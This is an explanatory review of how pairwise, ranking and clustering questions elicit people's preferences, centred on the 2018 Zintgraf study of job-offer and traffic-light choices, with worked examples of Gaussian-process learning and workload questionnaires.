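# Pairwise, Ranking and Clustering Questions for Learning Preferences: What User Studies Show

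## Pairwise, ranking and clustering questions, and how studies measure their burden

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions. Film recommenders, household robots and the training of language models on human judgements all depend on it. The choice of question form matters because people tire, and a person who gives up early or starts answering carelessly leaves too little good data for a system to learn from.

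In an invented example, Ana has five job offers that differ in salary, the number of days a week she may work from home, and the length of the probation period.

| Offer | Salary (thousand euros) | Days at home | Probation (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 58 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 46 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 60 | 0 | 6 |

A query is one question put to Ana, together with the options it shows. In a pairwise query, she sees two job offers, A and B, and picks the one she prefers, say A. In a ranking query, she puts several offers in order, for example A, B, C, E, D. In a variant, she inserts a new offer into an existing ranking. In a clustering query, she sorts the offers into groups by preference, for example A as the best, B and C as good, and D and E as bad. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues built all three query types into one decision-support tool and tested it on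 people with similar job offers (*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, 2018).

Ana's three answers reveal different amounts about the same tastes. Her pairwise answer gives no information about C, D or E. Her ranking shows which film she prefers in every pair, while her clustering leaves open whether she prefers B to C. A system can extract statements such as "B over E", known as derived pairs, from a ranking or a clustering and use them to update its model of her. A group comparison is related to a clustering query, but the system forms the groups and the person only judges them, for instance by saying which of two groups of films is better.

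All these queries are based on the assumption that Ana's preferences follow a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options she prefers. Suppose hers is the salary in thousands, plus 3 for each day at home, minus 1 for each month of probation. Offer A then comes to 52 + 9 − 2 = 59, and B, C, E and D come to 58, 56, 54 and 46. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that people have no direct access to these numbers but use them to compare options, with some random error. Ana therefore picks A over B when u(A) + ε₁ > u(B) + ε₂, where u is her utility and each ε is a random error. With 59 against 58, a small error is enough to make her pick B on another day, but it would take a very large one to make her pick D over A.

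### Relative and absolute answers

All of Ana's answers so far are relative, since they place one offer above another. An absolute answer gives a single option a value of its own: a number of stars, a thumbs-up, a mark out of seven. Only the absolute kind conveys distance. "A over D" holds no trace of the thirteen points between them, and if every one of Ana's utilities rose by ten, none of her choices would change. (Usage varies here. What Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, call the "rankings" protocol is a choice between two responses, in other words a pairwise query.)

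The usual argument for relative answers starts from how unnatural it is to express preferences as numbers. Zintgraf and colleagues observe that people readily say they prefer one film to another, but hardly ever say they like a film to degree 0.4. Scores may also drift with a person's mood, or even with the weather. Rating also depends on an agreed scale, which a choice between two options does not need. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that people need training in what each score means before they can rate well, and even then one person's 4 may be another person's 3.

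There are reasons to doubt that comparisons are always easier than ratings, however. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) argue in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that ratings can be cheaper and easier, and that a few of them quickly show roughly where an item stands. They add that the value of a comparison depends heavily on the pair, since comparing what turn out to be the two worst candidates in the pool does little to help find the best. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) also says comparisons can be demanding, because the person has to evaluate two items at once, while a rating may take a single click. The advantage of comparisons probably also depends on the length of the items, and is likely smaller for two long essays than for two job offers that fit on a card.

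Logic does not settle the question either. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that direct comparisons may be more accurate data than scores, even though scores can be sorted into an order and an order cannot be turned back into scores. Scores would be at least as informative if people compared two things by silently scoring each and then ordering the scores, but people may compare in some other way that produces fewer errors. The claim that relative answers are easier, quicker and steadier is therefore three empirical claims, each of which needs its own test.

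The obvious way to test whether a person's answers are consistent is to ask the same questions again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days, and the researchers counted how often they chose the same response both times. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, use a different measure, agreement between people, to assess answer formats for image captions. This is reasonable when one caption fits the picture better than another, but two people can disagree about job offers without either being mistaken.

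### Time and number of queries

Time is the easiest measure to collect, because the software logs it. But studies measure it over different intervals, so their figures are not directly comparable. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, timed each query from when the person received the material to when they submitted an answer. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which compares ways of judging computer-generated gestures, reports the time per page, and Shah and colleagues recorded the time for a whole task.

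Time is also an ambiguous sign of difficulty. People may answer slowly because the choice is hard, the text is long, or they like looking at the options, and they may answer quickly because they have stopped caring. Time is still a reliable measure of how many hours of attention the questions take.

How to interpret the number of queries a person answers depends on the rule for stopping. If everyone has one minute, a high count shows little more than that each query was quick. If people continue until they are satisfied, they may have answered many queries because each was easy or because they needed that many to make progress.

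### Perceived effort and the NASA-TLX

Perceived effort is how demanding a person says the queries were, as distinct from how long they took. The simplest way to measure it is to ask one question with a rating scale. Zintgraf and colleagues offered two replies, that the effort was okay or that it was too much. Koppol and colleagues used a nine-point scale for mental effort. Two replies can show that most people tolerate a format, but not which of two tolerated formats is more demanding. A nine-point scale allows finer distinctions, but its ratings are absolute, so it is again unclear what a 6 means.

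The best-known instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. It divides workload into six parts: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) describes the full procedure. The person first answers fifteen pairwise questions, one for each possible pair of parts, about which part contributed more to their workload. They then rate each part from 0 to 100. The final score is the average of these ratings, weighted by how often the person chose each part.

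Suppose that Ana, after a session of ranking, rates mental demand 70, temporal demand 60, effort 55, performance 30, frustration 20 and physical demand 5, and that in the fifteen choices she picks them 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times respectively. Her weighted score is (5×70 + 4×60 + 3×55 + 2×30 + 1×20 + 0×5) / 15, or about 56. Many researchers skip the fifteen choices and take the plain average, the "raw" TLX, which for Ana is 40. Because the same session can score so differently, a reader has to know which version a study used. It is not clear which is better. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo quote Hart's own review, in which the raw version was more sensitive in some studies, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in still others.

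The TLX measures different kinds of burden separately. Someone may find a ranking query mentally hard but not frustrating, or a long run of pairs easy but frustrating. Studies that publish only the total lose this distinction, a criticism that Pahr and Di Bartolomeo repeat from earlier work. They also warn that the performance scale runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, which makes mistakes more likely. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) points out that people fill in the form from memory after the task, so it records the effort they recall. The HRI Scale Database, a university catalogue of questionnaires, gives the scale 38% against its guidelines for scale development in its entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025). Some studies use a single item from the form. Koppol and colleagues, for example, used only the frustration question, which is a legitimate measure of frustration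 but not of overall workload.

### Reaction time on a secondary task

Researchers can also try to measure mental load without asking participants about it. Koppol and colleagues placed a coloured circle beside the main question and had participants press a key whenever the circle turned pink. A longer reaction time is taken to indicate a heavier load, because attention is limited and the more of it the main question takes up, the later participants notice the change.

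This measure does not depend on memory or on how people interpret a scale, but it does depend on how they divide their attention. Someone who treats the circle as the real test will react quickly however demanding the main question is. Koppol and colleagues also note that a question that takes longer gives the person more chances to respond to the circle, which may itself alter the reaction times. The second task also adds a burden that ordinary users would not have. Reaction times and reported effort can point in opposite directions, and when they do, neither can be assumed to show the true load.

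### Felt understanding, trust and the final ranking

Felt understanding is a person's own report that the system has grasped their preferences. It is worth measuring because people may abandon a tool that they feel doesn't understand them. But a system might model Ana's utility function closely and still leave her feeling misunderstood, or make her feel understood with one lucky suggestion. Testing whether it has learned her preferences requires something to check against, such as a known utility function or her later choices. The wording of the question also matters. Zintgraf and colleagues asked whether the algorithm understood the person's preferences and suggested better jobs over time. This combines two questions, and a person who saw the offers improve might say yes for that reason alone.

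Trust is the person's willingness to rely on the system's recommendation. Ana could feel well understood by a system and still want to check its choice of job herself, so a study has to measure trust separately. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, measured it with a statement about whether participants trusted their results with a given method to be optimal. Participants risk nothing by agreeing with such a statement, so accepting a recommendation that had real consequences for them would be stronger evidence of trust. Even then, their trust would not show that the recommendation deserved it.

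Many studies end by asking people to rank the methods. This is the most direct evidence of which method they would rather use, and because the answer is relative, it needs no common scale. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top method was good or only the least bad, or how much people preferred it to the second. The ranking by itself also doesn't explain their preferences. People may have considered effort, control, novelty and the look of the screen, but the studies don't record how much each one mattered.

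### Who answers what, and in which order

In a within-subject design, every participant uses every method. Someone who tends to give high marks will give them to all the methods alike, so the researcher can compare each person's ratings with one another, and participants can rank the methods at the end. In a between-subject design, each participant uses only one method. Shah and colleagues, for instance, randomly gave each person either the scoring or the comparing version of a task. This prevents experience with one method from affecting a participant's view of another, but participants can't rank the methods, and the researcher has to compare marks from different people. Koppol and colleagues mixed the two designs and declined to compare such ratings across their two separate groups of participants because, they argued, people use the scales differently.

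In a within-subject design, the order of the methods matters. By the third method Ana may be tired, practised, or much clearer about what she wants from a job. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) describes a memory bias in favour of whichever technique a person used last. If everyone answered pairwise queries first and clustering queries last, researchers could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of its position. They therefore vary the order, either at random, as Zintgraf and colleagues did, or by counterbalancing, which means using every possible order equally often. Three methods have six possible orders, and four have 24. Koppol and colleagues compared four methods with 72 participants in each kind of task, enough for three people per order. Varying the order spreads these effects evenly across the methods but does not remove them. It works less well when the effects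 are asymmetric, for instance if ranking first makes later pairwise queries easy but answering pairwise queries first does not help with ranking.

### Quick per query, slow overall

Suppose now that Ana has eight offers, that a pairwise query takes her 4 seconds, and that ranking all eight in one query takes her 60 seconds. Per query, the pairwise format is fifteen times as fast. But the length of the whole session depends on what the system has to learn and how it chooses the pairs.

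| Aim | Pairwise queries | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best offer, with each winner meeting a new one | 7 | 28 seconds |
| Full order, with pairs chosen in the light of earlier answers | at most 17 | at most 68 seconds |
| Full order, with every possible pair | 28 | 112 seconds |

The last row counts every pair among N options, N(N−1)/2, which is the exhaustive design that *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* used. The middle row shows the saving from active query selection, in which the system uses what it has learned so far to choose the next options to show (the figure assumes that Ana never contradicts herself). If only the best offer matters, pairwise questions take much less time. If the system needs the whole order, the single slow query takes less time than asking about every pair, and it may also take less time than asking about actively selected pairs. Perceived effort could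 favor either format, since Ana might call each of the 28 choices easy but the session as a whole tedious.

Studies can also divide the time by the number of pairs it produces. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) counts seconds per pair as well as seconds per item. Ana's 60-second ranking implies all 28 pairs, at about 2 seconds each, compared with 4 seconds for a pair she judges directly. This comparison somewhat overstates the ranking's advantage, because the 28 pairs are not separate judgements. If she mistakenly puts her worst offer at the top, that one error makes seven pairs wrong.

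## What each kind of answer tells the learner: the 2018 simulation

A ranking of eight offers implies 28 pairs, but a system need not use all of them, and the ones it uses affect what it learns. Zintgraf and colleagues gave the same learning method pairwise, ranking and clustering answers, all expressed as pairs. They first tested it on a simulated person whose utility function they had written, so they could check how close each kind of query came to the best available option.

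### From comparisons to a model of utility

The system begins without a formula for Ana's utility. Instead it uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. For every possible job offer, the process supplies a mean, the current best estimate of the offer's utility, and a variance, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. A further ingredient, the kernel, sets how closely the utilities of two offers go together. Zintgraf and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel, which has this form in its simplest version:

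k(x, x′) = exp(−½‖x − x′‖²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two offers once their attributes are on a common scale. At a distance of 0.5 the kernel is 0.88, and at a distance of 3 it is about 0.01. If Ana's answers raise the estimated utility of one offer, they also raise it for offers with nearly the same salary, days at home and probation, but hardly change it for very different ones. The system can therefore estimate the utility of offers she has never seen.

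Updating such a model is simple when people report numbers, but Ana only compares. The 2018 method takes its solution from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, who take the random error in each utility to be normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The probability that Ana picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the √2 appears because both offers carry an error. With Ana's utilities of 59 and 58 and a σ of 1, she picks A about 76% of the time. The system applies the formula in reverse. When she picks A over B, utility functions that give A the higher value become more probable and the others less so. For several pairs, it multiplies the probabilities, which amounts to treating every pair as a separate piece of evidence.

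The updated distribution is no longer exactly Gaussian, so the system approximates it with a Gaussian centered on the most probable set of utilities. This is called the Laplace approximation. Chu and Ghahramani prove that finding this set is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck on a less probable peak. Researchers still use this combination of model and approximation. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on it, and *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies it to learning which language model a person prefers.

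### Choosing the next option

After each answer the system has to select another offer to show. An offer with a high estimated utility is a safe choice, while an uncertain offer might turn out to be better still. Zintgraf and colleagues balance the two with a rule called expected improvement. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, give it as

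EI = (μ − μ⁺) Φ(Z) + s φ(Z), with Z = (μ − μ⁺) / s,

where μ and s are the estimated utility of a candidate and its standard deviation, μ⁺ is the highest estimate among the options seen so far, and φ is the normal density.

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the best offer so far has an estimate of 0.60. One candidate has an estimate of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The formula gives 0.054 for the first and 0.076 for the second. The system therefore shows Ana the second offer, which is probably worse but has a fair chance of being much better.

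Brochu and colleagues tested the rule with five people, who searched for a target picture among 38 images of materials by repeatedly saying which of two looked more like it. Over 50 searches per method, expected improvement needed 8.6 queries on average, against 18.4 when the system chose the new image at random. Always showing the image with the most uncertain value took 17.9, hardly fewer than random choice. The test was small, and matching a picture is different from preferring one job to another, but expected improvement needed less than half as many queries as either alternative. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives a newer rule that often did better than existing ones on benchmark problems.

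### The four queries

Every session in the 2018 method begins with two options, and each later step adds one more, chosen by expected improvement. The query types differ in what the person does with the new option. Suppose Ana ends up with seven offers and her true order is A, B, C, E, D, F, G.

Each pairwise query compares a new offer with the winner of the last comparison, so seven offers take six comparisons. If A, the best offer, comes first, it wins all six, and the answers don't directly show how the other offers rank. If the offers arrive from worst to best, each new offer wins, and the six answers give the complete order.

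For ranking, the method uses the variant in which Ana inserts each new offer into her list, and the system extracts the six neighbouring pairs, such as A over B, B over C and C over E.

In the study's clustering queries, one offer stands alone as the best. With two groups for the rest, Ana's answer has the form

best > C₁ > C₂,

and the system derives |C₁| + |C₁| × |C₂| pairs from it, where |C₁| and |C₂| are the sizes of the groups. If Ana names A as the best, B, C and E as good, and D, F and G as bad, the system gets 3 + 9 = 12 pairs. It compares A with the three good offers and each good offer with each bad one. It does not add A over D, F and G, although her answer implies those pairs too.

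The study also defines a top-rank query, in which the person ranks only the top few options and leaves the others in one group. If Ana ranks her top three, her answer gives six pairs again: A over B, B over C, and C over each of the four remaining offers. Zintgraf and colleagues included this format because detail about the best options might be enough to find the maximum quickly.

In every format except the pairwise one, Ana may rearrange earlier offers when a new one arrives. The system keeps the pairs from her earlier answers, even if they contradict the new ones. Zintgraf and colleagues found no significant difference when they removed the contradictions.

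### Information in an answer

One way to compare the formats is to count the possible answers to each. An answer with n equally likely outcomes carries log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit when both replies are equally likely. These counts are for seven offers and, for every format except the pairwise one, cover the possible final lists or groupings.

| Query | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Pairs the method derives |
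|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, six comparisons | 2⁶ = 64 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Top-rank, top three | 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 | 7.7 | 6 |
| Clustering, best plus two groups | 7 × 2⁶ = 448 | 8.8 | 12, with groups of three and three |
| Ranking | 7! = 5,040 | 12.3 | 6 |

These are upper limits on the average. If the offers arrived in random order and Ana made no mistakes, the seventh would beat the best of the previous six only one time in seven, so her answer would usually be predictable. In that case, the six comparisons would carry about 4.7 bits. Expected improvement favours offers that have a chance of winning, so it should bring the figure closer to 6. The clustering figure also depends on letting the group sizes vary. If the designer fixed the groups at three and three, only 140 answers would be possible, and the maximum would fall to 7.1 bits.

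A ranking query also takes more work to answer. Seven offers can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and twelve yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 4,096 cases, so a system that asked only pairwise questions would need at least 13 to be sure of recovering any order. Peters and Procaccia (2021), in *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting*, note that sorting algorithms can rank m options with a number of questions that grows no faster than m log m, and they design methods that need fewer on average when the system already has some idea of the person's preferences. Ana has to do similar work in her head. To place a seventh offer in a list of six, she might compare it with one in the middle, then with one in the half where it belongs, and then perhaps with one more, so a single ranking query can require about three pairwise judgements.

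Some of this information is also more useful than the rest. If Ana makes no mistakes, six pairwise comparisons are enough to find the best of seven offers. The order of D, F and G can help only indirectly, by improving the model that chooses what to show next.

### What the derived pairs leave out

In the table, a ranking carries twice as many bits as six comparisons, yet the method turns it into six pairs, the same number as in the pairwise format. Without errors, this would lose nothing, because A over B and B over C together imply A over C. With errors, some of the information in a ranking lies in which offers end up next to each other, but the formula for a pair uses only which of the two is higher.

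Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues show in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that a system can misjudge preferences if it counts only neighbouring pairs in each ranking. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which gives every option a weight and fills a ranking from the top, drawing each option from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose three offers have weights 6, 3 and 1. Over many rankings, the strongest comes above the weakest six times as often as below it. But in the most common order, strongest, middle, weakest, those two are not neighbours. In the rankings where they are neighbours, the strongest comes above the weakest only about 3.7 times as often as below it. A system that counts only neighbouring pairs will therefore underestimate the gap, however many rankings it collects. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that this kind of error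 occurs whenever the weights differ, and that it disappears if the system uses all the pairs, or all those involving the top few options.

Their proof does not directly apply to the 2018 method, which assumes normally distributed errors, learns from a few answers by one person, and keeps neighbouring pairs from earlier, shorter lists. But it gives reason to suspect that the method learns less from a ranking than it could. If so, the simulation understates the advantage of ranking queries.

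When a ranking is complete, using all its pairs seems to be a reasonable remedy. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) finds that this performs about as well as modelling each ranking as a whole. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tried both methods on rankings of three to five images of a simulated robot arm. In two of the three tasks, one or the other had the highest success rate among the methods that learn from preferences. However, a vision-language model ranked the images, so the experiment provides little evidence about human mistakes.

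Partial orders, such as Ana's groups, are harder to handle. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports that taking every pair from a partial order and weighting them equally can leave an error that remains even with unlimited data. The 2018 rule differs slightly because it omits a few pairs, but it also gives equal weight to pairs from one act of sorting. Each offer in Ana's good group appears in four of the twelve pairs, so one mistake in placing an offer counts four times. Twelve independent yes-or-no answers could carry 12 bits, while her clustering carries at most 8.8. The calculation can therefore make the model more certain than her answer justifies.

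Another option is to avoid derived pairs. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) works out formulas for a Gaussian process that learns directly from a choice of one or more options from a larger set, so each choice enters the calculation once.

### The simulated user and the results

For the main experiment, Zintgraf and colleagues gave every option five attributes, or objectives, and defined the simulated user's utility as

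u(v) = w₁f₁(v₁) + … + w₅f₅(v₅).

The weights w add up to 1, and each function f rises from 0 to 1 with its attribute, either in a series of smooth steps or along a cubic curve. The researchers drew new functions and a new set of available options at random for each run. They added normally distributed errors to the utilities, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in one condition and 0.1 in the other. When two options lie 0.05 apart, a simulated user with the small error almost always picks the better one, while one with the large error does so only about 64% of the time.

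The simulated user answered pairwise and ranking queries by comparing or sorting these noisy utilities. For clustering, the researchers used K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary because there is no general agreement on how people form groups. K-means also uses the numerical utilities, which the researchers assume real people cannot access. The clustering result therefore applies to a user who groups items in an unusually orderly way, and a person who sorts by salary alone or wants groups of equal size would produce different groups and different derived pairs.

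Pairwise queries did worst per query when results were averaged over 100 runs for each condition. They approached a high utility more slowly than the other three formats and levelled off at a lower value. Their disadvantage was greatest with the large error. Full ranking generally did best, but its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant with the large error. The simulation is therefore much stronger evidence for asking about more than one pair at a time than for asking for a complete order.

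Pairwise queries also came last when the system had extra help at the start. Zintgraf and colleagues assumed that more of each objective is always better and built this into the system in two ways. The first was a linear prior, an initial guess that utility rises in a straight line with every objective and that all objectives matter equally. The second was a set of virtual comparisons, never shown to the person, between each selected option and two imaginary ones, one with the worst possible value on every objective and one with the best. The linear prior improved early results but limited later improvement if it stayed in place. The best combination removed the prior after five queries and kept the virtual comparisons throughout.

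### Why pairwise queries did worst

Zintgraf and colleagues believe that ranking and clustering performed better because they gave the system a better estimate of the whole utility function, which helped it choose better options to show. In two example runs with two objectives, the pairwise method found a nearly optimal option but estimated utility poorly elsewhere, while the ranking method's estimate was good over most of the range. The explanation is plausible, but the two runs only illustrate it and do not test it. The picture-search experiment, in which always asking about the most uncertain image barely helped, does not necessarily contradict it. That experiment varied which options people saw, while the simulation varied the kind of answer given, and fuller answers about well-chosen options may help even if asking about badly chosen ones does not.

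The pairwise method may also have done worse because it collected less data. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that it had the fewest comparisons, but argue that this cannot be the only cause, because the other methods also reached a higher final utility. That argument is not conclusive, since extra comparisons can raise final utility as well as the speed of learning. With the large error, an option that is better by 0.05 loses a single comparison 36% of the time. If it loses in the pairwise format, it drops out of later queries because only the winner is compared with a new option, whereas in a ranking it stays in the list and the simulated user judges it again at the next step.

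The repeated judging may have given ranking and clustering an advantage that they would not have with real people. This is an inference from the procedure, and the study does not test it. At each ranking or clustering step, the simulation drew new errors for every option in the list, including those it had already placed. By the time the list held seven options, it had made 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 27 noisy judgements, including six of each of the first two options. Six pairwise comparisons involve only 12. Averaging six independent judgements reduces an error of 0.1 to about 0.04. The system never averages the judgements directly, but it keeps the pairs from every step and can benefit in a similar way.

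Ana's list, by contrast, stays on the screen. When a seventh offer arrives, she will probably look for its place and leave the other six where they are, unless something strikes her as wrong. An early mistake may therefore remain for the whole session. If the system enters the same neighbouring pair again at each step, it will count one old judgement several times, and its confidence will rise without any new information. Her inconsistencies may also not be independent random errors. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that people may be inconsistent because they cannot tell similar options apart or because they hold several conflicting utilities at once. If Ana is torn between money and free time, asking her again and averaging her answers will not resolve the conflict.

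Repeated judging probably does not explain the whole result, because pairwise queries also came last when the error was 0.01 and there was little noise to average out. But it could explain part of their larger deficit under high noise. A revised simulation could test this by drawing one error per option and keeping it for the whole session, or by letting the pairwise method ask 13 questions for every six ranking queries, so that both methods made about the same number of noisy judgements.

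Zintgraf and colleagues also plot utility against the number of queries, not time, so every method has the same number of options at each point. If placing an offer in a list takes Ana three times as long as choosing between two, six ranking queries take her as long as 18 pairwise ones. In that time, the pairwise method could have shown her 19 offers instead of seven. The simulation had no time limit, but the people who later tried the same three formats had one minute for each.

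## Job offers and traffic lights: the 2018 studies with people

Simulations can show how quickly each kind of query leads to a good option, but finding out what the queries are like to answer requires people. Zintgraf and colleagues ran two studies with people. In the first, online workers looked for a job on behalf of an invented character. In the second, two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used the tool to choose between traffic-light settings. Ranking was the favourite format in both studies, although it did not score best on every measure.

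### The one-minute job search

Zintgraf and colleagues randomly generated 50 job offers with the same three attributes as Ana's: salary, days a week at home, and months of probation. They wrote a utility function over these offers and a persona that described in simple words what someone with that function wants from a job. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and answered the queries as the persona would. The researchers collected 50 responses.

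Each participant used all three formats in random order, for one minute each. Each format began with a comparison of two poor offers. The researchers had picked three such pairs in advance and assigned one to each format at random. After every answer, the system chose a new offer by expected improvement, as in the simulation, but it started with a flat initial guess instead of the linear prior that had helped there. The three formats worked as they had in the simulation. For clustering, participants sorted the offers into a single best job, good jobs and bad jobs. The researchers left out the top-rank format because they thought it would matter more in larger studies, where there are too many options to rank in full.

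Because participants acted as a persona, the researchers could score every offer they reached, which they could not have done with people's own tastes. But a description in words leaves room for interpretation. Suppose participants acting as Ana read that salary is important, that working from home is a clear plus and that a long probation is a small drawback. In Ana's utility function, a day at home is worth 3 thousand euros, so offer A scores 59 and offer B scores 58, and she prefers A. A participant who took a day at home to be worth 2 thousand would arrive at 56 for A and 57 for B, and would choose B. The researchers would count this as a loss of utility, even though the participant had answered carefully.

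Acting out someone else's preferences also changes what the survey answers mean. If participants felt understood, they felt that the system had grasped that person's preferences rather than their own, and the effort they reported included keeping that person in mind.

### Speed, effort, understanding and preference

| | Pairwise | Ranking | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered in one minute | about 15 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
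| Seconds per query | about 4 | 6 to 7.5 | 6 to 7.5 |
| Effort | acceptable to most | acceptable to most, but "too much" slightly more often | acceptable to most |
| Felt understood | most often | least often | in between |
| Preferred as a tool | in between | most first places, fewest last places | lowest |
| Utility reached per step | similar | similar | similar |

Zintgraf and colleagues chart the survey answers and describe them in general terms, without percentages or significance tests in the text. With 50 responses, small differences could easily be due to chance. If all 50 people choose between two formats, a two-sided sign test reaches the usual 5% level only when the split is 33 to 17 or wider. For a question with two possible replies, such as the one about effort, the test counts only people who reply differently for the two formats. If there are six such people, all six must differ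 in the same direction to reach the 5% level. The researchers write that clustering came lowest "consistently", which suggests a clear difference, but a format that people called too much effort "slightly more often" may not differ from the others.

Everyone had the same minute, so time per query is the simplest result to interpret. A ranking or clustering query took between one and a half times and almost twice as long as a pairwise one. For ranking, this is less than the number of judgements would suggest. Even someone who places each new offer efficiently may need up to 25 mental comparisons to build a list of ten. At 4 seconds each, those would take 100 seconds, yet participants built lists of about that length in 60. Much of the time probably goes into reading the new offer, which people do once per query in every format. The extra 2 to 3.5 seconds would then be spent finding the right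 place for the offer and putting it there. A list of ten also implies an order for 45 pairs, one for every 1.3 seconds of work, although the system learned only from neighbouring pairs.

The effort question offered just two replies, so it shows only that most people will tolerate any of the three formats for a minute. Participants complained slightly more about ranking queries than clustering queries, although the two took about the same time, so time does not fully explain the difference.

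People most often felt understood when they answered pairwise queries. This result is hard to interpret because the same question also asked whether the algorithm had suggested better jobs over time. Every session opened with two poor offers, so almost any sensible suggestion would have looked like an improvement. Participants also had more chances to see an improvement in the pairwise format, where they saw about 16 offers, compared with 9 to 11 in the other formats. At any given step, the system did not find them better offers than it did in the other formats. The researchers did not ask about trust.

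In the final question, participants ranked the three formats by how much they would like to use each as a tool to help them make a decision. Ranking received the most first places and the fewest last places, even though it was the format that least often made people feel understood. These answers were predictions, since participants had used each format for one minute, on a choice that had no consequences for them, and had to imagine using it for their own decisions.

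### Similar utility from all three formats

Pairwise queries had a disadvantage in the simulation but not in the studies with people. All three formats reached similar utility at each step, and participants completed five to seven more steps in a minute with pairwise queries than with the other formats. Given equal time, the pairwise format was probably at least as good as the others.

The missing linear prior does not explain the change, since pairwise queries had come last in the simulation even without it. The task may have been too easy to separate the formats. A system that ignored the answers and picked each new offer at random from the 48 outside the opening pair would have shown at least one of the five best offers in 62% of sessions after nine queries and in 84% after fifteen, which leaves little room for more informative answers to help. The simulated user also had five objectives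 to balance, while the participants had three attributes.

The way people rank may also have brought the formats' results closer together. Participants probably did not judge the whole list afresh at every step, as the simulated user did, and if so, their rankings gave the system less new information per query. The result fits this explanation, but it also fits the others. Participants' misreadings of the persona would also have made any difference between formats harder to see, because someone who misunderstood how much a day at home was worth would make the same mistake in every format.

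Zintgraf and colleagues report the utility of the offers that participants reached, but not how closely the system's model matched the persona's utility function. In the simulation, they attributed ranking's success mainly to a better model of the whole function. The experiment with people therefore does not show whether ranking still produced a better model without improving the offers reached in such a short search.

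### Why people may have preferred ranking

The popularity of ranking surprised the researchers. They suggest that people preferred it because it gave them more control over the process and let them compare a new offer visually with the earlier ones. The researchers had expected clustering to be the easiest and most popular format, since people only had to sort jobs into three categories. They say they have no good intuition about why it was so unpopular.

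The researchers did not test whether control or visible alternatives made ranking successful, and neither is a sufficient explanation by itself. Clustering also let people rearrange earlier offers and required them to keep track of all of them, so it should have been popular too if only those two things mattered. Visibility could still explain why people preferred ranking to pairwise queries, where losing offers drop out. Researchers could check this by showing the earlier offers beside each pairwise query. If visibility is the reason, much of the preference for ranking should disappear.

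An older study suggests that how much people like ranking also depends on the length of the list. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, which Zintgraf and colleagues cite as an earlier use of the job-offer scenario, Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) had 32 people try eight ways of entering their preferences about holidays. There were 27 possible holidays, each combining one of three locations, one of three kinds of accommodation and one of three types of trip. In one task, participants laid out cards for all 27 on a table, from most to least preferred, and could put equally good ones side by side. After each task, they rated effort and liking on seven-point scales. They rated ordering the cards as the most effortful task and liked it least.

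The two ranking tasks were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2018 one. Fixing the order of 27 holidays, even without ties, takes at least 94 yes-or-no answers, compared with 22 for ten job offers. The participants in 2012 also faced all the cards at once, while those in 2018 started with two offers and added one at a time. Another 2012 task supports this explanation: when people ordered only three values at a time, such as the three locations, they rated the effort low and liked the task relatively well. The one-minute limit kept the job lists short, so the 2018 experiment provides little evidence about whether people would still prefer ranking after ten minutes, when the list might hold 50 offers.

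Pommeranz and colleagues also found that people do not always like a task less when it takes more effort. In one task, participants adjusted the expression of a cartoon face on a button to show how they felt about a holiday. They rated the effort at 3.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary rating scale, but liked the two about equally, at 4.2 and 3.9. The researchers concluded that people may accept extra work if it allows them to express more. This could also explain why participants in 2018 preferred ranking, even though they called it too much effort slightly more often. But the 27 cards were unpopular even though they allowed people to express a great deal, so there is a limit to how much work people will accept in order to express more.

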